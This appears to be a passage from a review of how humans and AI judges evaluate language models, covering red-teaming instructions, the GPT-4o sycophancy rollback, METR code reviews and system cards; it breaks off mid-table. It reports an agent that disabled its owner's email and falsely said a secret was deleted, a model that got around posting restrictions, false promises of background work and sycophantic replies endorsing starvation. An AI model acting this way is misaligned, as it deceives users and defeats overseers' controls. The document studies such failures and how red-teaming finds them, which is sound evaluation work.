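Job titles and self-reported expertise are poor substitutes for testing evaluators' ability. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who said they were experts in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students with training in the subject. The study's explanation is that the recruitment platform's "English language" category did not make clear to workers that it meant linguistics.

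Even people with real credentials may lack the expertise a particular task needs. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians in HealthBench disagreed less when judging cases in their own specialty, and found no effect. They inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually judged, so they could have missed a real difference. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading barely changed the disagreement, which suggests that it did not come from a few unsuitable people.

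Agreement among specialists depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct and reached an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

Psychiatrists disagreed much more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026). Three of them rated 360 AI responses after an extensive calibration session to align their standards. Their intraclass correlation, another statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The study attributes the disagreement to different professional views of what a good response is, and says better calibration could not resolve it. That conclusion is too strong, because each psychiatrist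 rated each response only once, which leaves their own consistency unknown, and the study elsewhere allows that more calibration might help.

*VERA-MH* (2026) reports much higher agreement in the same field, at 0.77 between practicing clinicians who judged the safety of simulated conversations. Its developers had narrowed the rubric's questions and arranged them so that each answer determined the next question. The two projects used different material and asked about different qualities, so the rubric alone can't explain the higher agreement, but the narrower questions probably removed some of the differences in outlook that divided the psychiatrists. That helps developers who want a single safety standard, but not those who want to learn how psychiatrists' views differ.

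### Specialists and AI judges

AI judges using listed criteria now often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowd workers and models on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters scored 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's feelings. The median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while crowd workers agreed with the experts less.

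Gemini tended to agree with experts more on the qualities where experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 qualities). The correlation for crowd workers was only 0.17, so the qualities experts found hard to judge were not consistently the ones crowd workers found hard. Experts agreed most about what was visible in the text, such as practical advice, and least about whether a reply communicated an understanding of someone's experience. All the replies came from human supporters, so the study doesn't show how well any of these raters would judge a chatbot's empathy.

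Medical evaluations have had similar results. In *VERA-MH*, AI judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. *MedRealMM* (2026) had a physician panel and three AI judges apply 1,797 rubric criteria to the same replies, and the judges agreed with the panel about as well as they agreed with each other. The judges and the panel agreed less about what a reply should contain than about what it should avoid. For GPT-5, agreement measured by AC1, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.77 on the first and 0.92 on the second. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because AC1 runs high when nearly all labels are the same, as they would be if few replies contained the faults.

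In all of these comparisons, the judges are given the criteria. An AI judge that applies a specialist's rubric the way the specialist does has shown that it can recognize the failures the rubric lists. The comparisons don't test whether it would object to the same unlisted failures as the specialist. There is reason to doubt that it would, because in RubricBench, models' own rubrics left out about half of the human criteria.

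### How long the advantage may last

Experts can recognize a wrong answer by knowing the right one, but this becomes harder as models improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks. In translation, professionals in a study by Freitag and colleagues ranked every human version above every machine version. In WMT's 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues found human translations in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The languages and texts had also changed, so the difference between these results can't be attributed to better models alone. Still, professional annotators now often evaluate machine translations that are at least as good as the human ones they would once have used as a standard. For 2026, WMT planned to have no human reference translation for many language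 pairs.

Raters can find faults in work they could not have produced. The 13 translators in Popov and colleagues' study scored the best machine system above the human translation for accuracy (83.7 against 80.8 out of 100) but below it for fluency (84.1 against 87.1). Scoring took them more than six minutes per segment. Expert judgment of strong models will probably depend increasingly on time and reference materials. In *MedRealMM*, physicians' own answers to patients improved when they had both.

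AI evaluators are also getting better at marking errors. The two that Popov and colleagues tried found at most 44% of the errors that the translators marked, fewer than the advanced English speakers did. *Beyond Prompts*, which built on this work, describes an evaluator that detects errors at an expert level for about a twentieth of the cost. Experts may therefore have already lost most of their advantage in routine error marking for well-studied languages.

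But researchers calculate such scores from the errors that experts marked. If the evaluator finds a real error that every expert missed, it is counted as a false alarm, and an error that both the evaluator and the experts missed doesn't lower the score. An expert-level score therefore can't show whether the evaluator is better than the experts or misses the same errors they do. One way to find out is to ask experts which of the evaluator's extra marks are real errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* found that a second pass over existing annotations improves even experts' ratings, including when the first pass was automatic.

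## How instructions shape what red-teamers find

A rater judges outputs that somebody else requested. A red-teamer also decides what to ask the model, so the instructions she receives affect which outputs exist to be judged. If nobody writes to the model as a frightened person who has just lost a job, the model never produces its comforting reply to that person, and no rater can object to it.

The ideal study would give comparable groups of people different instructions and count the faults each group found. The nearest substitutes are a comparison of data from separate red-teaming exercises and an experiment with AI agents as the attackers.

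### An open brief

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the first large exercises of this kind, in which the AI developer Anthropic had 324 American crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it misbehave. The instructions suggested topics, asked workers to be creative and limited each conversation to a single topic. The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. At each turn, workers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

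The workers made 38,961 attempts. Many were predictable, such as efforts to draw out insults, but small groups of attempts surprised the researchers, including some about animal abuse and some that subtly sought misinformation.

The total number of attempts overstates how many people's ideas went into the data. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts. They must have averaged over 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Anthropic paid most of the workers per set of five conversations, and some workers saved time by reusing one sentence with different words slotted in.

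The brief was also less open than it looks. Workers were told to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which suggests foul language more than bad advice. Reviewers later tagged 1,000 of the conversations by topic, and the most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts that involved writing code, although the models' training data included Python programs. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but wanted to encourage creativity, and they admit they don't know how prescriptive to be. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The staff knew the models better, so the instructions may not have caused that gap.

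One result does favor the open brief. The reviewers often chose "Other", even though they had 20 tags that the researchers had compiled from published lists of harms, industry moderation rules and the 100 most harmful conversations. The professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study almost never used that label. The crowd workers had evidently tried things that the list did not cover. But the tags describe what an attempt was about, so they don't show that the model failed in a new way.

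### Assignments drawn at random

Google DeepMind's exercise two years later worked very differently. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a program wrote a separate assignment for every conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule from the company's content policy that the red-teamer should get the model to break
- how adversarial to be, at one of three levels
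- a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group that the output should target

The program picked the values at random, apart from the topic. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations, which averaged 16 turns.

Random assignment spreads attempts out because it stops people from choosing the targets they find easy. Red-teamers who choose their own targets return to subjects they know and to weaknesses that have already worked, especially when they are paid by the piece. STAR's red-teamers could not choose to focus on one rule or one group, and the company paid them for their time. Their attempts were therefore spread fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. STAR matched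 participants to the groups their attacks targeted, and the team had not recruited enough participants for those three groups.

The random draw almost guarantees this evenness, so it doesn't show that structured instructions cover more of what can go wrong. To examine this, Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from STAR, Anthropic's exercise and a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023. A program placed conversations with similar text close together on a map and divided the map into 20 clusters, which reviewers labeled by topic.

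Weidinger and colleagues describe STAR's clustering as "low" in one place and as similar to that of the other exercises in another. The counts support the second description. The three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's sampled conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Weidinger and colleagues are right that open instructions did not consistently produce broader coverage than structured ones, but structured instructions did not consistently produce broader coverage either. STAR's red-teamers concentrated on race, gender and medicine because the assignments sent them there, which is an advantage for a developer who wants to test particular rules thoroughly.

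Red-teamers with a narrow assignment can still notice other problems. STAR's form also asked them whether the model had broken any other rule. In conversations aimed at a demographic group, the model broke the assigned rule in 26% to 29% of attempts and at least one rule in 35% to 41%, depending on whether the red-teamer belonged to the group. Recording only violations of the assigned rule would therefore have missed a good number of others. However, the form did not ask about faults outside the policy's rules.

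Weidinger and colleagues expect that fixed assignments could also make it harder for experts to use their specialist knowledge. They suggest giving experts the parameters as a source of ideas instead.

### What users flagged

The same map included conversations that real users of a Google system flagged in 2023 because the model did something undesirable. These conversations are the best available check on whether red-teamers test the areas where ordinary users have problems. The table gives the share of each dataset in six of the 20 clusters.

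| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

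Of the 3,165 flagged conversations, 954 were about advice and recommendations. The three red-team datasets together had only 88 such conversations out of more than 11,600. The user who has lost a job would probably fall into this cluster, and a red-teamer in any of the three exercises would have had little reason to play that user.

The clusters are topics, though, not types of failure. A model may show the same overconfidence when it recommends a laptop and when it answers a medical question, so a red-teamer could find the fault without testing the cluster where users encountered it. The exercises also tested different systems. STAR's interface did not let people upload files, which rules out most image analysis, and its designers chose particular rules to test and did not plan to look for poor recommendations.

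Red-teamers shouldn't simply copy the users' distribution either. Help with a crime is rare, but it is much more serious than a dull restaurant suggestion that a user might flag, so a developer has good reason to search for it out of proportion to how often it occurs. Developers go wrong when they treat a clean red-team report as evidence that the model gives sound everyday advice, because none of these exercises tested that.

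### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

Instructions also determine what counts as a find. Because Anthropic had not defined harm, Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge how successful each of 1,000 attempts had been. With the attacker's rating included, agreement (measured by kappa) was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. It rose to 0.55 when they left out the attacker's rating. Attackers may have overrated their own work, or they may have understood their aims better than the reviewers did, but nobody can say whose ratings were right without a definition of harm.

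STAR had written rules, but people still disagreed about how to apply them. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't" and explained their ratings. If they were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating with reasons. All three ratings stayed in the data. Two annotators who answered "probably broke" and "probably didn't" were only one point apart, so their disagreement didn't go to an arbitrator even though they had reached opposite verdicts.

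Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. The annotators' written reasons showed why they disagreed, which a majority vote would have hidden. Some thought that a fictional story containing stereotypes promoted them, while others thought it merely depicted them. Some excused the model when the attacker had tricked it. The policy had left both questions open, so a developer can use the explanations to see which clauses to clarify. Arbitrators usually accepted part of each side's argument.

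The choice of annotators also mattered. For conversations about a particular group, members of that group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the figures were 50% and 41%. Members more often objected to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. These results suggest that members notice or mind different things, but they don't show that members are more accurate, because STAR assumed from the start that members are the better judges of offense against their own group.

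Researchers who automate this step rely on someone else's answers to the same questions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five contained an original definition of harm, while 23 contained none. They then ran eight automatic evaluators from these papers on the same outputs. For 1,040 responses that one of the researchers had also labeled by hand, the measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model under attack. Based on the hand labels, the rate was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

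The eight evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 of those responses, or 89%, and nearly all of these were failed attacks. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes in the hand labels, so agreement was lowest where it was most needed. Two evaluators gave opposite results on which model was easier to attack. One of them had flagged many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single person's labels are a fragile standard, but the disagreement among the evaluators doesn't depend on those labels.

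### Rewording the same assignment

Anthropic's exercise and STAR differed in far more than their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of which used human red-teamers. The instructions ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Some defined every category of harm, while others didn't define harm at all. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may give testers instructions with almost nothing in common.

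The researchers took instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's. An AI model rewrote each set for every combination of three areas of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model then acted as the red-teamer and generated 100 attacks from each version. The researchers ran each attack against five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which they could analyze 20,812. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

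The effect of specificity depended on the harm:

| Harm | Broad area named | Narrower area named | Specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

For two of the three types of harm, success fell as the instructions became more precise. Only for psychological harm did it rise between the middle level and the most specific one, and that rise was large enough that very broad and very specific instructions both beat the middle level overall.

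Feffer and colleagues think that naming a notorious danger triggers the target's defenses, and one result fits this well. When the target was GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad wording to about 5% with either of the narrower ones. Alternatively, the broad wording may do better because it lets attackers pursue milder harms, which the target guards against less closely and the success rate counts the same as grave ones.

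Red-teamers succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. But after adjustment for the other differences, they did better with short instructions than with long ones. They succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% against 18.7% without).

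The findings on examples and definitions are much weaker than 20,812 attempts would suggest. The researchers did not add or remove either, and the rewriting kept whatever examples and definitions the five original texts had. Judging by the averages, two of the five had examples and two had definitions, so each comparison is between two texts and three. Any other difference between those groups could have caused the result. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, and saw the same patterns, but this can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the text. An easy way to do that would be to delete the examples from one text and add some to another.

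People might also react differently from the AI attackers. A person can ask what the instructions mean, draw on experience or get bored. Feffer and colleagues suggest that definitions lower the success rate because they make refusals more likely. If the attacking model was the one refusing, definitions might not affect a human red-teamer who had agreed to do the job. Examples could help both people and models by giving them something to imitate. But imitation could also narrow what they try, as it did for Parmar and colleagues' crowd workers, and a success rate doesn't show whether the successful attempts were all alike.

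The instructions with the highest success rate would not necessarily uncover the most unlisted failures, mainly because of how the experiment defined success. Each set of instructions named a harm, and an attempt succeeded if the target complied with a harmful request. An attempt that exposed an unexpected fault without getting the target to comply would probably have been recorded as a failure.

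In the experiment, the area of harm affected the odds of success about as much as the target model did. Switching from one area of harm to another typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for switching target models. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". That conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, and it is a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results.

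### How new kinds of failure came to light

Several reports from 2026 describe failures that earlier tests had not covered and explain how someone first noticed them. We can't tell from these reports which instructions work best, because developers choose what to publish and seldom write an article about a fault that a routine test catches before release.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used an open brief and a realistic setting in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave AI agents their own email accounts, files and chat channels, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. They were looking for problems that arise when a model has tools, a memory and several people to deal with, rather than familiar weaknesses such as invented facts. The paper reports at least ten significant security breaches. In one case that few checklist writers would have thought of, an agent that had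 agreed to keep an outsider's secret disabled its owner's email setup to get rid of a message. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often such failures occur, since a single case is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They also had no comparison group working from a checklist. The participants were AI researchers with two weeks and a live system, and their expertise, the time or the access could explain their success just as well as the open brief does.

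In other cases, people discovered problems during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could pursue a task for very long periods. The company's pre-release evaluations missed some of its behavior, which staff discovered while using the model under monitoring. In one instance, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the task instructions called for a public posting. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then published the results.

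OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that checks the whole course of the work. Many existing controls had checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. The new tests add failures to the list only after somebody has seen them happen.

Users can also provide the first sign of a problem, even if they don't complain. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the assistant had caused it, without giving them a list of failures to look for. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, the assistant kept promising to finish work in the background,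 which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it ended eight replies in a row with the same question instead of taking the obvious next step.

STAR's map suggests that red-teamers rarely look for everyday irritations like these. Most of Sheahan's examples break some general principle in the Model Spec, such as honesty, so they are unlisted only in that no specific test covered them. The method also starts from signs of displeasure, so it would probably miss a harmful reply that pleases the user, such as flattery or the comforting message to someone who should be filing a claim today.

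Some faults only show up across many conversations. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the habit "crept in subtly" and did not show up as a sudden drop in a test score. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and the company did not at first find this especially alarming. A rater who reads one reply with one goblin has no reason to object and may even find it charming. Someone has to count across thousands of replies to notice the pattern, and neither a longer checklist nor a more open question would prompt an individual rater to do that.

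*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red-teaming an effective way to find vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them. One response is to test models before release under conditions that resemble real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that existing test suites may be too narrow to cover the uses that could make a new model misbehave, and that simulated deployment is better at revealing new kinds of misbehavior and how common they will be. The paper keeps traditional tests for rare and extreme cases, which a simulation of normal use would seldom reach.

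## When testers' impressions conflict with scores

A tester who notices something wrong before a release still has to convince the people who decide whether to go ahead. Those people may have to weigh hundreds of good test results against the opinion of a colleague who dislikes the new model but can't explain why. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model. The company followed the scores, released the update, and withdrew it within days.

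### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran the update through automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, their choices between answers and their usage. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with harm by malicious users.

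Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI considered holding the update back based on these comments alone, but launched it because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about going hungry. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

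By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call." It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

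### A known fault without a test

The testers had noticed that something was wrong but had not identified the fault, so this was not simply a case of intuition beating measurement. The nearest description in OpenAI's account is a change in tone and style. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure was a known one, but the test plan did not include it. Some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet turned that work into release tests. A checklist of the Model Spec's principles, marking those with no test, might have exposed the gap.

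The good A/B test result also did little to contradict the testers. Many people like flattery, at least at first, so a sycophantic model can do well in such a test because it flatters users. The test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that had helped train the update.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He thinks researchers tend to trust measurements over gut feelings, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to believe they cover everything. But even several hundred tests can't rule out flattery if none of them measures it.

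### How often the feeling is wrong

This case is famous because the testers' impression turned out to be right. Companies don't usually publish an account of a launch that made a tester uneasy and then went well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the others. Lambert says that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out why. He also quotes Jeff Bezos's maxim that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

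To see why the rate of false alarms matters, suppose 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault that no test measures. Each tester independently feels uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones.

| Condition for an alarm | Faulty updates caught (of 10) | Sound updates flagged (of 90) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester, who feels uneasy | 6 | 18 | 25% |
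| Two testers, both uneasy | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% |
| Two testers, at least one uneasy | 8.4 | 32.4 | 21% |

If every alarm canceled an update, even the strictest rule would cancel one sound update for each faulty one. If an alarm only led to two more days of testing, alarms that are right a quarter of the time might be good enough. Requiring both testers to agree makes the alarms more accurate but misses more than half of the faulty updates. Real testers also talk to each other, so a second opinion will often add less than it does here.

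### Code that passes its tests

The best figures on how far scores and human verdicts diverge come from software. METR, an AI evaluation organization, has compared automated tests with full human reviews of the same code. The reviewers could point to particular lines, so their verdicts were much firmer than a feeling about a chatbot's manner.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent did not see the original programmers' tests, and it passed all of a task's tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

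Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other faults in code quality, and one did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes each on average. The original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the tasks, so the agent's work was useful, but its test score overstated how good it was.

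The percentages mean little because they come from only four patches, and METR itself advised against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The manual reviewers also worked from a list rather than from general impressions. They checked each patch for five kinds of failure, including a broad category for other code quality problems. The comparison is therefore between a narrow automated check and a broader list applied by people.

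METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and they gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

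To see how harsh the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower before it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

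The 68% figure provides the closest thing here to a measured false-alarm rate, because it means experienced reviewers objected to about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted. Some objections may have been justified, since standards change, and the reviewers had to work without the automated checks they normally run. They also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many rejections probably concerned finishing touches. With only 47 patches, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

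The adjustment assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they sometimes do, the models' true scores are lower than the adjusted figures. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the frontier, so the present gap may be quite different.

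METR has since added more tasks that call for judgment, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on its latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The split in the two earlier studies between what a program can check and what an expert has to judge therefore persists in newer models.

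### What people add when they talk

An impression may be vague because nobody has asked the tester to explain it. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared scores with written and spoken comments. Twenty people judged eight texts by four models. Five people used each of four scoring methods: a five-point scale, yes-or-no questions, choosing the best and worst of four texts, and comparing texts in pairs. Everyone could write comments, and the researchers watched them work and interviewed them afterwards.

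In the interviews, 45% of the participants said they found it hard to decide whether a text was honest. Some thought honesty was a matter of emotion, or felt they needed to know the writer's intent. The form required an answer to every question about quality, so these participants' scores looked as definite as anyone else's. A developer who saw only the scores would not have known that some participants were unsure what they were rating.

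Participants used the comment box irregularly, often only after a supervisor reminded them that they could write down what they had just said aloud. Most of the written comments applied the criteria on the form, but some raised new ones. Popp and colleagues found the spoken feedback more informative and recommend combining it with the five-point scale, the cheapest of the scoring methods. The study shows that conversation adds information, but they did not test whether it improves detection by planting faults or counting how many each method uncovered. Conversation also requires a supervisor in the room, which few large rating projects could afford but a company with a handful of expert testers could.

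### Making an impression usable

OpenAI's managers had little to investigate in the comment "It felt slightly off." With a transcript of the exchange about hunger, anyone could send the same message to the old and new versions 20 times each and count the harmful replies. If the new version produced 14 and the old one 3, the managers would have evidence that didn't depend on one person's taste.

A second tester should try the model before hearing what the first one thinks. If both complain about its tone, the company has a better reason to look into tone, even if neither tester can name the fault. If they complain about unrelated things, each complaint may still be right, but neither supports the other.

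Testers can also state how confident they are, as METR's maintainers did. A confidence rating of 7 out of 10 means little by itself, so the company has to keep a record of how often each tester's warnings turn out to be justified. Planting known faults in test models would build that record faster. Learning whether their warnings were justified also helps testers develop reliable intuition.

Finally, the company needs a written rule for what happens when a tester raises a concern, and it needs that rule before anyone has a launch date to protect. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative evidence is a real change, but it doesn't specify how much evidence or how many testers are required. A reasonable rule might be that one concrete example, or two independent complaints about the same quality, automatically delays the release for a few days of targeted tests. Testers would then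 have to show only that the problem is worth investigating, not that the model is unsafe.

### Impressions in the 2026 system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, now give qualitative findings a formal place. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The section on primary behavioral evidence begins with reports from pilot use, starting with "casual reports". For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had policy experts read the transcripts of long test conversations to complement the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has a section on how the models perform in cases that users had flagged. But a finding's place in a card doesn't show how much weight it had, or whether a casual report could have delayed the release.

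Judgment plays a clearer role in decisions about dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The company holds this view "with some uncertainty" and, acting on that doubt, kept the previous model's biological safeguards on the public version. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

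In these cases the qualitative findings made the model look less dangerous, whereas OpenAI's testers had given reason for caution. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed evidence from Anthropic's November card. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. But the card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations.

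Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher biology threshold, and thinks such decisions are usually good. But he objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, without making clear what result would have crossed the threshold. He doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that some of the reassuring conclusions in an earlier card rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings call into question.

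Companies have an incentive to accept favorable impressions more readily than unfavorable ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) tells customers that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. A company that uses testers' opinions to advertise a model should also be willing to investigate when testers say something feels wrong.

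## Checklists and judgment in medicine, software inspection and prediction

Researchers in medical schools, software engineering and psychology compared written criteria with expert judgment long before people began rating chatbots. They could often check their results in ways that AI developers can't, by having many people score the same performance, counting the faults in a document or waiting to see whether a prediction came true.

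### Scoring doctors

In an objective structured clinical examination, a candidate moves through stations, each with a short task such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner watches and scores the candidate's performance. With a checklist, the examiner ticks off specific actions, such as supplying oxygen. With a global rating, the examiner scores the whole performance, or a few broad aspects of it, on a scale.

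Critics of checklists say that they reward thoroughness over skill. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 senior medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family physicians, each of whom interviewed two actors playing patients. The practicing physicians received the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores. An experienced doctor may recognize a condition after a few answers and skip questions that a beginner needs to ask, losing a checklist point for each one.

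However, the practicing physicians' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than the students', so the examiners may have been rewarding an experienced manner. The effect also seems to depend on the checklist. When internal medicine residents in four years of training took a total of 27 stations, only one station had global ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that didn't.

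A 2015 systematic review combined 45 studies that had used both checklists and global ratings in simulated clinical tasks. Examiners agreed about equally well with either method, with a pooled reliability of 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent between stations (0.80 against 0.69) and between items on the form (0.92 against 0.66). The higher consistency between items is hard to interpret, because an examiner whose liking for a candidate influences every item will also rate the items consistently. Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76. According to the review, checklists performed better than earlier work had suggested, but each task needs its own checklist, while one global scale can be used for many tasks.

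### Why the results differ so much

Individual studies are often far from these averages:

| Setting | Reliability of checklist | Reliability of global rating |
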